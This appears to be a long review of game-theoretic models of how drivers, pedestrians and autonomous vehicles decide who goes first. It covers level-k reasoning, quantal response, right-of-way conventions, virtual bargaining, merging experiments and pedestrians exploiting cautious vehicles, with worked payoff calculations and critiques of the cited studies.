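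The decision tree was safer and faster than the leader-follower planner, even though it used a fixed forecast. But it scored its plans with the same payoffs that the researchers had used to train the simulated drivers, which probably helped it. With 20 cars on the road, the safety zone around its car was violated in 31.8% of 200-second runs. Tuning two of the decision tree's settings reduced this to 27.5%. The zone includes a margin around the car, so not every violation is a crash, and both figures are only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

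Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, extended the approach to four-way junctions, T-junctions and roundabouts without traffic lights. Their level-0 driver drives aggressively because it plans as if all the other cars were standing still. Level-1 drivers expect this aggression and are cautious, while level-2 drivers expect caution and are aggressive. Three level-1 cars blocked one another at a T-junction, and groups of three level-2 cars collided at all three types of junction. These failures don't happen every time; the researchers chose starting positions that would show them. Groups with a mix of levels generally resolved their conflicts.

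Calculating every driver's reasoning takes too long for a large simulation, so Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the results. Its actions matched those from the full calculation in 97.8% of test cases, and they used it to simulate 30 cars on a road network with 15 junctions.

They also built an AV controller that estimates each driver's level. At every step, it compares the driver's action with what a driver at each level would have done, and raises the probability of the closest match by a fixed amount. Unlike in Bayes' rule, the size of this increase does not depend on how much better one level fits the action than another. If drivers at every level would have done the same thing, the estimate does not change.

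### How much depends on level 0

The two simulators use "level 1" for opposite kinds of driver. In the junction simulator, level-1 drivers are the cautious ones. In the highway simulator, according to *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), level-0 drivers are the most cautious and level-1 drivers the most aggressive, with level-2 drivers in between. Traffic that never changes lanes is easy to predict, so a driver trained in it learns to drive fast and change lanes often.

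This choice can make a large difference, as in the narrow gap. If level-0 drivers yield instead of going, every action in the level-k table is reversed. With the same payoffs and the same 10%, 60% and 30% mixture of levels, the share of encounters in which both cars go rises from 16% to 36%, and the share in which both yield falls from 36% to 16%.

Level-1 drivers yield if level-0 drivers go more than 3% of the time, so a level-0 driver who tosses a coin leads to the same higher levels as one who always goes. The modeller still has to decide whether level-0 drivers go more or less often than that, and laboratory evidence doesn't settle the question. Li, Oyler and colleagues took their mixture of levels from an experiment on coordination games. Even if that experiment correctly measured how many steps ahead people reason, it could not show what a driver who reasons no steps ahead does on a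 highway.

### Drivers who change level

Fixed levels also prevent a driver from learning during an encounter. Two level-1 drivers at the gap would wait forever, each still expecting the other to go. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, model a driver that can switch levels. They first trained drivers at levels 1, 2 and 3, then trained another driver whose only choice, every half-second, was which of those levels to use. This driver picks its level from the positions and speeds it can see, without estimating anyone else's level.

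They tested the drivers in simulated merging on a stretch of road modelled on Interstate 80 in California, with 4 to 28 cars:

| Driver | Collisions in traffic one level below | Collisions in traffic of its own kind | Collisions in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level 2 | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Changes level | (not applicable) | 1.2% | 1.5% |

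Each fixed-level driver did best in the traffic it had trained in. The level-1 driver did especially badly in other traffic, and about nine in ten of its collisions in mixed traffic were with the car in front.

The driver that changes level was much safer in mixed traffic, but it was also the only one trained there. A fairer comparison would include a driver that also trained in mixed traffic but chose its acceleration directly, without using levels. Köprülü and Yıldız took the road layout and typical speeds and gaps from recordings of Interstate 80, but their evidence that the new driver is more realistic is that it crashes less. It still collides in 1.5% of merges, far more often than human drivers do.

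### Allowing for mistakes

Quantal response models let people make errors, but make costly errors rarer than cheap ones. If U is the expected payoff of each action, a driver goes with probability

P(go) = e^(λU(go)) / (e^(λU(go)) + e^(λU(yield)))

where λ is the driver's sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 the driver chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. This is the formula that inverse reinforcement learning used for trajectories, with λ now separate from the payoffs.

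In a quantal response equilibrium, which Lian and colleagues credit to McKelvey and Palfrey, each driver responds in this way to the other's actual probability of going, errors included. Let both drivers at the narrow gap go with probability *p*. The expected payoffs are still −200*p* for going and 2*p* − 6 for yielding, so

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(202*p* − 6)))

The equation can't be rearranged to give *p* directly, but a computer can find it by trial and error. For λ = 0.1 per second, *p* is 12.57%. At this value, going is worth −25.1 seconds and yielding −5.7 seconds, a difference of 19.4 seconds. Multiplying the difference by 0.1 gives 1.94, and 1 / (1 + e^1.94) is 12.57%, which matches *p*.

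| Sensitivity (per second) | Each car goes | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 22.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 88.8% |
| Unlimited (mixed Nash equilibrium) | 3.0% | 0.09% | 5.8% | 94.1% |

At a sensitivity of 0.1, mistakes make crashes about 18 times as common as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. They also reduce standoffs, but each driver's expected payoff falls from −5.9 to −8.2.

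Allowing for errors doesn't remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium. At λ = 0.1 there are two more solutions, in which one car goes about 65% of the time and the other almost never goes. Similarly, if an AV always yielded, the human driver would go in 65% of encounters and hesitate in the other 35%, even though going is clearly better.

If the AV visibly commits to going, then going becomes 196 seconds worse for the human driver than yielding, and the formula predicts that the driver will make that mistake only about three times in a billion. This is plausible only if the driver has seen the AV. A driver looking at a phone doesn't become more careful because the crash would be worse. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) criticise λ as a catch-all for different causes, including indifference between actions,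 conflicting aims and an incorrect model. A planner that treats inattention as a low λ will underestimate the most dangerous errors.

Lian and colleagues applied quantal response to a car turning left across oncoming traffic. The turning car chooses among three accelerations and the nearest oncoming car among five. A neural network trained on recorded trajectories adjusts how sensitive the choices are to payoffs in each situation. In simulations, this model was more realistic and efficient than models based on Nash equilibrium. But the network also learned payoff weights that vary with the action, so allowing for errors may not account for all of the improvement. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier quantal response model of lane changing that reached 91.5% accuracy on American highway recordings. In that model, rationality changes with the time spent deciding.

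### Which model fits recorded drivers

*Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) reports that level-k models reproduced up to 77% of driver policies on US Highway 101 and 72% on Interstate 80. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) explains how such a comparison works. For each situation a driver encountered, the researchers compare how often the driver chose each action with the probability of that action under the level-1, level-2 and level-3 models. They count a success when a statistical test detects no difference. This standard is lenient because a test with few observations often misses real differences.

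Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models on the same traffic, which they filmed with a drone at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The recordings contain 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, and the analysis concentrates on cars turning left or right. The models belong to three families:

- All drivers are level 0, and consider only the best or the worst outcome that each action could have for them.
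- Drivers are a mixture of level 0 and level 1, with quantal errors. The fitted mixture was about half and half.
- Drivers choose an action from a pure Nash equilibrium, also with quantal errors.

The equilibrium models fitted best overall, which is surprising if equilibrium requires more reasoning than drivers can manage. But they fitted best only when the modelled drivers considered a range of possible trajectories for the other cars. With a single typical trajectory per manoeuvre, the equilibrium model predicted new data worse than any of the other 24 models.

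These models may also have benefited from measuring a driver's errors against the nearest equilibrium. At the narrow gap, going belongs to one pure equilibrium and yielding to the other, so neither would count as an error, and the model would give each a probability of 50%. It would be consistent with everything drivers did there without predicting who goes first. The same would be true to some extent of any recorded encounter with several equilibria.

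No model was best in every situation, and how closely drivers followed a model's predictions depended more on the situation than on the model. Drivers were much more predictable while making a right turn than while preparing for a left turn, and less predictable when a pedestrian was present. Sarkar and Czarnecki conclude that an AV should choose its model of other drivers to suit the situation.

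Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki later addressed the objection about level 0 by giving it more realistic behaviour. Their level-0 driver is either accommodating, and waits whenever waiting is safe enough, or non-accommodating, and proceeds whenever that is safe enough. A level-1 driver watches what the other has done, works out which safety thresholds would be consistent with it, and responds. They tested these and other models on 1,678 turning encounters from Waterloo and Germany:

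| Model | Left turns, Waterloo | Right turns, Waterloo | Left turns, Germany | Right turns, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating level 0 | 82% | 91% | 92% | 82% |
| Level 1, responding to the new level 0 | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Near-equilibrium, accepting any action that is safe enough | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| Level-k with quantal errors (sensitivity 0.5) | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |

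The two kinds of level-0 driver together matched every encounter. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki take this as strong support, but a match was almost guaranteed because the two rules cover both waiting and proceeding, and the safety threshold is adjustable. The near-equilibrium model matched more encounters than the level-1 model in most columns, but only by assuming that drivers cared very little about safety. The test for the quantal model was stricter than for the others, because a match required it to assign the observed behaviour a probability of at least 50%.

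Most turning drivers waited for oncoming traffic, and the accommodating-driver rule, which involves no reasoning about the other driver, described them better than any of the strategic models did. An AV most needs a model for the remaining drivers, who made up at most 18% of each group.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki propose a planner for the AV that keeps every model consistent with what the other driver has done so far, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result across those models. In three simulated situations, including a parked car pulling out into traffic, this planner and the level-1 model succeeded more often on average than the equilibrium models or level-k with quantal errors. At the narrow gap, an AV using this planner would yield until B's behaviour had ruled out every model in which B goes.

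## Settling who goes first by rules, conventions and signals

Drivers often settle who goes first by following a traffic light or a priority rule, or by flashing their headlights, so they don't usually have to rely on reasoning about payoffs alone.

Suppose a light at the narrow gap shows green to one car, chosen at random, and red to the other. If both drivers obey, each has an expected payoff of −2, compared with −5.9 in the mixed equilibrium. No enforcement is needed, because each driver's best response is to go if the other car yields and to yield if it goes.

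A traffic light produces what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device recommends an action to each player, using probabilities that everyone knows, and no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver randomises separately, so their choices usually clash. The light makes both choices depend on the same random event, which prevents both the crash and the standoff.

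The benefit disappears quickly if drivers misread the signal. If each driver independently confuses red and green in 1% of encounters, the expected payoff falls from −2 to −4. At 2% it is −5.96, slightly worse than with no signal, and almost all of the loss comes from crashes. A driver who acts on a wave or a flash should therefore keep watching the other car.

### Right-of-way law

A right-of-way rule replaces the random choice with a fact that both drivers can see, such as which car is on the main road or which arrived first. The rule favours one driver in each encounter, but a driver favoured half the time still averages −2. At the gap, the total delay is the same whichever fact the rule uses, as long as both drivers use the same one. In this sense, right of way is a convention that each driver follows because the others do.

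The law often doesn't settle who goes first through a narrow gap. 1News' *No room to pass* (2025) reports that New Zealand's road code and transport law give no definitive answer when parked cars leave room for one vehicle and there are no signs. The country's transport agency falls back on "mutual courtesy". Washington State law requires each driver to give the other at least half of the roadway, as nearly as possible, which is little help when only one car fits. A police officer quoted in HeraldNet's *Who yields on a narrow two-lane road?* (2017) takes this to mean that drivers must be courteous. But courtesy alone doesn't determine which of two prosocial drivers goes first.

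An AV needs a way to respond when another driver ignores a clear rule. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye published in 2017, turns a few common-sense duties into conditions that software can check. One is that right of way is given, not taken. An AV with priority may proceed when others let it, but if another car takes the space anyway, the AV must stop if it can still do so safely.

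The conditions depend on bounds on a vehicle's response time and braking. For example, an AV approaching the gap at 10 metres per second, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 metres per second squared, needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres to stop. If car B enters the gap while the AV is further away than that, the AV must give way, even if it has legal priority. The bounds also keep the AV from freezing, because it may assume that other people will behave within reasonable limits instead of preparing for anything they could physically do.

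This approach makes crashes less likely but does not settle who goes first. If a driver knows that the AV will always stop when possible, the driver can act as the leader at the gap and go early, getting 0 while the AV gets −4. That loss is small compared with a crash, but an AV that gives way at every gap will be slow.

### What two drivers would have agreed

Where no rule applies, drivers may still be able to see what they would have agreed on, which is the idea behind virtual bargaining. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, sketch a formal version, and Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Unwritten rules*, give a similar definition. A modeller would apply it in three steps:

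1. Identify the fallback, a Nash equilibrium that the players would end up in without an agreement.
2. List the feasible agreements. A pair of strategies is feasible if neither player's most profitable way of breaking it would harm the other.
3. Choose the feasible agreement with the largest product of gains, where a player's gain is the improvement on the fallback.

Multiplying the gains favours agreements that are good for both sides. Suppose one agreement gives the players 10 and 1, another gives them 5 each, and the fallback gives them nothing. The first has the higher total, but its product is 10, compared with 25 for the second. Misyak and Chater expect people to choose the equal split, because the disadvantaged player would never accept the unequal one. A planner that selects the equilibrium with the lowest total cost would choose the unequal split.

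Step 2 is where the theory departs from best response. Every Nash equilibrium is feasible, but so are some agreements that a purely self-interested player would break. Misyak and Chater tested this with a game in which each player can cooperate, defect or pay for a "boobytrap" that punishes defection. These are a player's own payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other sets a trap | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
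| **Cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| **Set a trap** | 29 | 29 | 9 |
| **Defect** | 40 | −100 | 20 |

Setting a trap always earns a player 1 less than cooperating, so a best-responding player never sets one. Without traps, the game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players defect and get 20. But an agreement that both set traps is feasible and earns each player 29. A player who breaks it by cooperating gains 1 without harming the other, while one who defects loses 129. The players do better still if each sets a trap just over one time in 14, which is enough to make defection unprofitable.

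Eighteen students played these games for money, with a new anonymous partner each time. When they could only cooperate or defect, they defected 92.5% of the time. When they could also set traps, they defected 8.9% of the time, cooperated 69.4% and set traps 21.7%. In this three-option game, the two players never both defected, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

Cooperating was the best response to people who set traps that often, which can explain the fall in defection. Against them, defecting earned about 8 on average and cooperating about 28. Best response cannot explain why people gave up some of their payoff to set traps at all. Some of those choices could be errors of the kind that quantal response models allow for. Misyak and Chater propose a game with a much weaker trap to test whether errors explain the traps, but they leave it for future work.

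### The shorter way back

At the symmetrical narrow gap, virtual bargaining doesn't settle who goes first, because the product of gains is the same whichever car does. Both drivers would agree to toss a coin, which is the correlated equilibrium again, but they have no coin that both can see. The theory is more useful when the drivers' positions are unequal.

In Warwick Business School's *Autonomous cars may be safest on their own roads*, Chater describes two vehicles that meet on a narrow country lane. If one has only a short way to reverse, both drivers can see that they would agree it should back up, so they don't need to discuss it.

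Suppose A would take 10 seconds to reverse to a passing place and B would take 15. The car that reverses loses twice its reversing time, because it must drive the same distance forward again, while the other car loses that time once. If they can't agree, each loses 60 seconds.

| | A loses | B loses | Product of gains over the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reverses | 20 | 10 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
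| B reverses | 30 − 15 = 15 | 30 | 45 × 30 = 1,350 |

A should reverse, even though A would lose less time if B reversed instead. If B needed more than twice as long as A, there would be no conflict, because A would rather reverse than wait. Chater adds that other drivers would give way to a tank or a minister's car whatever the layout of the lane. Virtual bargains therefore reflect power as well as convenience, and a model based only on lost time will miss some of them.

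### How a signal gets its meaning

Drivers also have to agree on what a signal means. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) examines how people do this without a common code. In a computer game, a sender could see which of three boxes held bananas and which held scorpions. The sender could put a token on a box, and the receiver then chose which boxes to open. Both wanted to find the bananas, and they had no other way to communicate.

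When there was one banana and senders had one token, they almost always used it to mark the banana. When there were two bananas, one scorpion and one token, they marked the scorpion 91% of the time, and receivers usually opened the other two boxes. Most of the 22 participants switched the token's meaning from "open" to "avoid" the first time it was useful, although they had a new random partner on every turn.

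The reversal depended on shared knowledge. Senders marked the scorpion only 48% of the time when a wall prevented the receiver from knowing how many bananas there were, and 32% of the time when the receiver could open only one box. A headlight flash can work the same way. It means "after you" if both drivers can see that the flashing car has room to wait, and something else if the car plainly can't stop in time. But the sender and receiver had identical interests, whereas two drivers at a gap would each like to go first.

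According to *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023), an AV would need a general theory of bargaining to bargain in this way, and game theory doesn't yet provide one. The AV would also have to know what the other person knows, and what that person thinks the AV knows. People can take much of this for granted because they have similar minds and upbringings, but engineers would have to build it into an AV or train the AV to learn it. Chater cites one working program, but it handles only the banana-and-scorpion game.

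*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* raises a more basic objection, that neither player has a reason to keep a bargain nobody actually made, or to expect the other to keep it. The first half of this objection has little force at the narrow gap, because once A expects B to yield, A does best by going, even without a promise. The second half is harder to answer. The theory has to show that both drivers will think of the same agreement, and in the lane example they do so only because both can see which way back is shorter.

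### Acting on perceived risk

Drivers might settle who goes first without solving a game or imagining a bargain. In *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) object to game theory as a model of driving because it assumes that players rationally maximise their payoffs and doesn't let them communicate, and because most traffic models built on it offer only a few discrete actions, such as merging or yielding.

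These objections apply most strongly to a two-by-two game played once. Level-k and quantal response models already relax the first assumption, and planners such as Sadigh's choose steering and acceleration from continuous ranges. Game theorists also have models of signalling, though few of the traffic models use them.

Siebinga and colleagues propose an alternative in which each driver has a plan and a belief. The plan is a path for the next four seconds that stays near the driver's preferred speed without much acceleration. The belief is a probability distribution for the other car's position at each of 16 moments in those four seconds. The driver continually updates this belief from the other car's position and speed, so every movement works as a signal. The perceived risk is the highest probability of the two cars overlapping at any of those moments.

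A driver keeps to the plan until this risk exceeds an upper threshold. The driver then looks for a small change, such as braking a little harder, that brings the risk below the midpoint between the upper threshold and a lower one. If no small change is enough, the driver considers full braking, full acceleration or coasting. Once the risk is below the lower threshold and two seconds have passed since the last change, the driver returns to the preferred speed.

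For example, suppose A plans to be 30 metres along the track in three seconds, just after two lanes have joined. A expects B to be at about 36 metres by then, with a standard deviation of 3. The cars are 4.5 metres long, so the probability that they overlap is 31%. If A's upper threshold is 50%, A carries on. If B then slows and A expects it at 33 metres instead, the risk rises to 69% and A has to replan. With a lower threshold of 20%, the new plan must bring the risk below 35%, which A can do by braking enough to be at about 27 metres.

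Siebinga and colleagues first tried the model on simulated pairs. When two cars started level at the same speed, the driver with the higher thresholds, the bolder of the two, went first, as expected. But when they raised the cautious driver's lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, the cautious driver accelerated and went first. This driver now replanned more often and, when one attempt failed, switched from braking to accelerating. The switch was easy because the model doesn't count high speed as a risk in itself.

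### Two people merging

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, put pairs of volunteers into linked driving simulators to see what people do. Each driver saw two cars from above, approaching a point where their lanes joined, and could only accelerate or brake. Neither had the right of way. The drivers couldn't see or hear each other, so they could communicate only through the movement of the cars. Nine pairs each completed 110 merges, all of which would have ended in a collision if both drivers had kept their initial speed.

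They collided in 28 of the 990 merges, or 2.8%. This rate is far higher than on real roads, but the only penalty for a collision was a 20-second pause.

The cars' starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. Each extra metre by which a car was due to lead at the merge point multiplied its odds of going first by about three. When two cars were due to arrive level, the faster one was less likely to go first, probably because it had started further back. In five of the ten conditions with a head start or a speed difference, the same driver went first in every collision-free merge, for all nine pairs. Personality could matter only in the closer cases. Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against calling drivers rude or courteous based on recorded merges, where researchers can't control how the cars start.

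The drivers also typically pressed a pedal by a fixed amount, held it for a while and then changed to another level, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep it until it stops working. This behaviour is good evidence against models in which drivers optimise at every instant, but weaker evidence against optimisation in general, since a driver could choose the best available plan at each decision and then hold it.

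Most pairs began with compatible moves, one accelerating and the other braking, even when neither car had an advantage. Siebinga and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers share an idea of who should go first. But every volunteer met the same partner 110 times, so each pair could have developed its own convention.

In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) then fitted the risk model to these drivers, with separate thresholds for each one. They also added errors in judging speed and a stronger incentive to act for whichever driver would customarily be held responsible.

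| In 990 merges | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point (collisions excluded) | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Cars that stopped completely | None | A few |

The model also reproduced the pedal-holding pattern and the way some drivers left all the adjusting to the other driver. It underestimated how much a speed difference affected who went first. The close match doesn't test how well the model predicts, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same merges and chose ten other settings by hand. They also didn't fit a game-theoretic model to the same data, so the experiment can't show which kind of model explains the data better. The model's main advantage is that it describes who goes first, how much room the drivers leave and how they use the pedals, while a two-by-two game describes only who goes first.

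### Lights and text on the vehicle

An AV can also carry an external display, such as a light strip or a text panel, to announce what it is about to do. At the narrow gap, such a message would be believable even though sending it does not itself change either side's payoff. If B believes a "going" display, B yields, and the AV's best action is then to go. An AV that intends to yield has no reason to display "going", because B would yield too and both would lose 6. However, two AVs could both display "going", so they would still need a rule for which message counts.

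A vehicle's display, called an external human-machine interface (eHMI), is also visible to people it isn't meant for. A pedestrian who sees "cross" on one vehicle may step into the path of another in the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment that used eye tracking to study whether eHMIs interfere with how pedestrians cross multi-lane streets. In its survey, 81.5% of participants believed that AVs improve safety and intended to use them, but only 36% fully trusted how AVs interact with others and how safely they operate. These answers measure attitudes, so they don't show whether a display makes crossing safer.

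Many studies examine how pedestrians respond to signals from AVs, but most use vehicles that follow a recorded path whatever the pedestrian does, according to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. Such experiments can show whether people understand a message, but not whether it helps when the vehicle is also responding to them.

### Conventions that change with the place

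Virtual bargaining could explain why conventions differ between places. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues compare past bargains to legal precedents. Once two people have settled a situation one way, both remember it, and it becomes the obvious answer next time. Drivers in two towns could face the same tie, settle it differently by chance and keep to different customs from then on.

A visitor doesn't know these precedents. Chater writes that an AV programmed to treat flashing headlights as permission to go would do better in some countries than in others. Flashing can also be a greeting, a warning, a complaint or a hint that something is wrong with the other car. Suppose B flashes at the narrow gap, and the AV thinks there is a 95% chance this means "after you" and a 5% chance it means "I'm coming". The AV should still wait, because it needs to be more than 97% sure that B will yield. It can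 also watch whether B slows down.

AVs could have the same problem with each other. Suppose one company's cars give priority at a narrow gap to the car going uphill, and another's to the car going downhill. When cars from the two fleets meet, both go if the first company's car is going uphill, and both yield otherwise. If each case is equally common and neither car reacts to the other, the average payoff is −103. Testing each fleet only against copies of itself would never reveal the problem, because those cars all follow the same rule.

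## Planning around pedestrians who expect the vehicle to stop

At a crossing without lights, most pedestrians wait for an approaching car, even where the law gives them priority. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, explains this as a game of chicken. The pedestrian has more to lose from a collision than the driver, and any driver may be drunk or not looking. An AV is never drunk or distracted, and its makers program it to obey the law and brake for anyone in its path. A pedestrian who knows this can step out whenever they want to cross, because the AV will always stop.

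The narrow-gap payoffs show that even a small chance that the driver won't stop can make waiting the better choice. If a pedestrian takes B's place, and being hit is as bad for them as losing a million seconds (about 12 days) instead of 200, they should go only if the chance that the car keeps going is below 6 in a million, compared with 3% for a driver. Few human drivers are that reliable, so people wait. For the prediction to hold in full, AVs would have to be that reliable, and pedestrians would have to believe it.

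Millard-Ball adds the condition that the AV must be far enough away to brake. An AV that needs 17.5 metres to stop can't yield to someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. Even an AV that always yields when it can will therefore get past anyone who hesitates too long, and it will come to a complete halt only where people arrive in an almost unbroken stream.

Busy city centres can be like that, and Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow there. Some trips would then shift to walking and cycling. Cities could respond by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving more of the street to pedestrians and moving drop-off points to the edge of the centre. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he thinks this disadvantage in traffic may also slow the adoption of AVs.

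The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports an expectation that self-driving cars would at first have some protection from pedestrians who take advantage of them, because pedestrians would not know which cars were driving themselves. Today's driverless taxis are easy to recognise, so they have mostly lost that protection.

### Whether people take advantage

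The best-known field evidence comes from driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. In *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) report that once local people learned that the minibus stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of it. Some pedestrians did so for fun while commuters sat inside. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021) add that people began doing this on purpose after a few days, about once every three hours.

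This confirms that some people exploit a cautious vehicle, but deliberate obstruction happened only once every three hours. A minibus in a town presumably meets many pedestrians in that time, and nearly all of them must have let it pass or crossed without meaning to obstruct it. The count also leaves out people who crossed earlier than they would have in front of a human driver, which is the behaviour Millard-Ball's argument is mainly about.

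*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022), which reviews Camara and Fox's own research and that of others, cites video, a questionnaire and modelling as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of AVs. The questionnaire records what people say about AVs, which may differ from what they do in the road. The modelling is Millard-Ball's own, so it can't be used to test his prediction.

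Laboratory games offer some further support. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play one-off games for money with either another person or an AI system. The players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a person but cooperated less with it. In a 2025 comparison, Karpus and colleagues found this difference in the United States but not in Japan. Exploitation may therefore depend on local custom, as the meaning of a headlight flash does. The games also leave out physical danger, since a player who misjudges an AI partner loses only a little money.

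Waymo could hardly run its driverless taxis at their present scale if pedestrians stopped them at every corner, but the number of rides doesn't measure how much time the cars lose when people step out in front of them.

### Sequential Chicken

Fox and colleagues proposed a model of this contest called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach the point where their paths cross, and each path is divided into boxes. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one box (SLOW) or two (FAST). Neither can stop or swerve, and they can signal only through their speed. Each wants to arrive early, and both suffer a large loss if they collide.

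If the vehicle is *y* boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian *x*, the value of the position is

v(*y*, *x*) = the equilibrium value of the game whose four outcomes are v(*y*−1, *x*−1), v(*y*−1, *x*−2), v(*y*−2, *x*−1) and v(*y*−2, *x*−2).

Each turn is a small game of chicken whose payoffs are the values of the positions it leads to. A computer solves the positions nearest the crossing point first and works outwards, though the first few can be solved by hand. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, count a crash whenever both players are in box 0 or box 1 at the same time, using two boxes so that a FAST player can't jump over the other.

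Suppose a crash costs each side 200 seconds, as at the narrow gap, and a turn lasts one second, so that each SLOW move loses half a second. If both players are two boxes away, every combination of moves puts both of them in box 0 or 1, and they crash. At three boxes they still have a choice (the vehicle's payoff comes first):

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | −200.5, −200.5 | −0.5, 0 |
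| **Vehicle FAST** | 0, −0.5 | −200, −200 |

Two SLOW moves lead to the hopeless position at two boxes, and two FAST moves cause a crash at once. If the moves differ, the faster player leaves the crossing as the slower one enters it. Let *q* be the probability that the pedestrian chooses SLOW. The vehicle is indifferent when

−200.5*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) = −200(1 − *q*), so *q* = 199.5/400, or 49.9%.

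The game is the same for both players, so each yields about half the time. In half of these games, both make the same move and crash.

As at the narrow gap, the game also has two pure equilibria, and identical players have no basis for deciding which of them should yield. Fox and colleagues propose a rule, meta-strategy convergence, for choosing among the equilibria. For identical players, it selects the mixed equilibrium.

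The same calculation extends to greater distances. If both players choose SLOW at four boxes, they reach the three-box game, which is worth about −100 to each. That is bad but better than a certain crash, so both players yield more often.

| Boxes from the crossing point (both players) | Chance that each yields on this turn | Chance of an eventual crash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% |
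| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 57% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |

Once one player yields and the other doesn't, the contest is over, because the player in front goes FAST from then on and the other keeps clear. Players who start far apart have many turns in which this can happen, so they rarely crash.

However, the chance of a crash never reaches zero. If the vehicle were certain to yield, the pedestrian's best response would be to go FAST every time, and the vehicle would never go first. In an equilibrium that treats the players alike, each must therefore sometimes refuse to yield, and occasionally both refuse until it is too late. Even if the penalty for crashing grows without limit, the chance of a crash from 20 boxes away only falls from about 1 in 500 to about 1 in 6,800, and from 10 boxes away it stays near 1 in 55.

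Part of this risk comes from the model's restrictions. Fox and colleagues state their result for players who signal only by their position, and suggest that other signals could reduce the probability of a crash. The model also doesn't let either player stop, which is the only reason the hopeless position at two boxes exists. At the narrow gap, where both cars can stop, the mixed equilibrium led mostly to standoffs instead.

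It is also unclear what the model predicts for unequal players. Camara and Fox write that the weaker side yields more often when a crash hurts it more, which would give drivers a reason to buy heavy cars and could start an arms race. Soni and Fox write that the stronger side yields less often while the pedestrian's behaviour stays the same. An ordinary mixed equilibrium gives neither result, because making a crash worse for the pedestrian would make the vehicle yield more, as at the narrow gap. The stronger side's advantage probably comes from the rule for choosing an equilibrium.

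### Estimating the cost of a crash

To predict anyone's behaviour, the model needs a figure for how many seconds of delay would be as bad as a crash. Researchers have estimated this figure from people's choices in increasingly realistic settings.

In the first setting, a board game, Camara, Romano and colleagues had 16 people play in pairs, each starting ten squares from the crossing point. On every turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then revealed the cards and moved. In three of each pair's six games, the first to cross won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither got any if they collided. The best-fitting penalty for a crash was about zero both with and without chocolates. This is unsurprising, since players could lose at most two chocolates in a crash and the instructions told them to try to cross first.

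In the next experiment, pairs of people walked towards a crossing point in a laboratory while a laser scanner tracked them. Camara and Fox report that only 11% of their actions differed from the model's optimal choices, and that they behaved as if a collision were as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. Camara and Fox suggest that the participants treated the task as a competition because they knew they were being watched and the room was very safe.

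In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality, which allowed collisions that looked dangerous. They asked 11 people to cross a virtual road as they would in everyday life, starting about 4 metres from the crossing point. A car approached from 40 metres away at 15 or 30 kilometres per hour, as the model directed, and never stopped. At an ordinary walking pace, a person would have reached the crossing point about two seconds before the car. But the pedestrian went first in only 9 of the 55 recorded encounters, and most people slowed soon after they saw the car.

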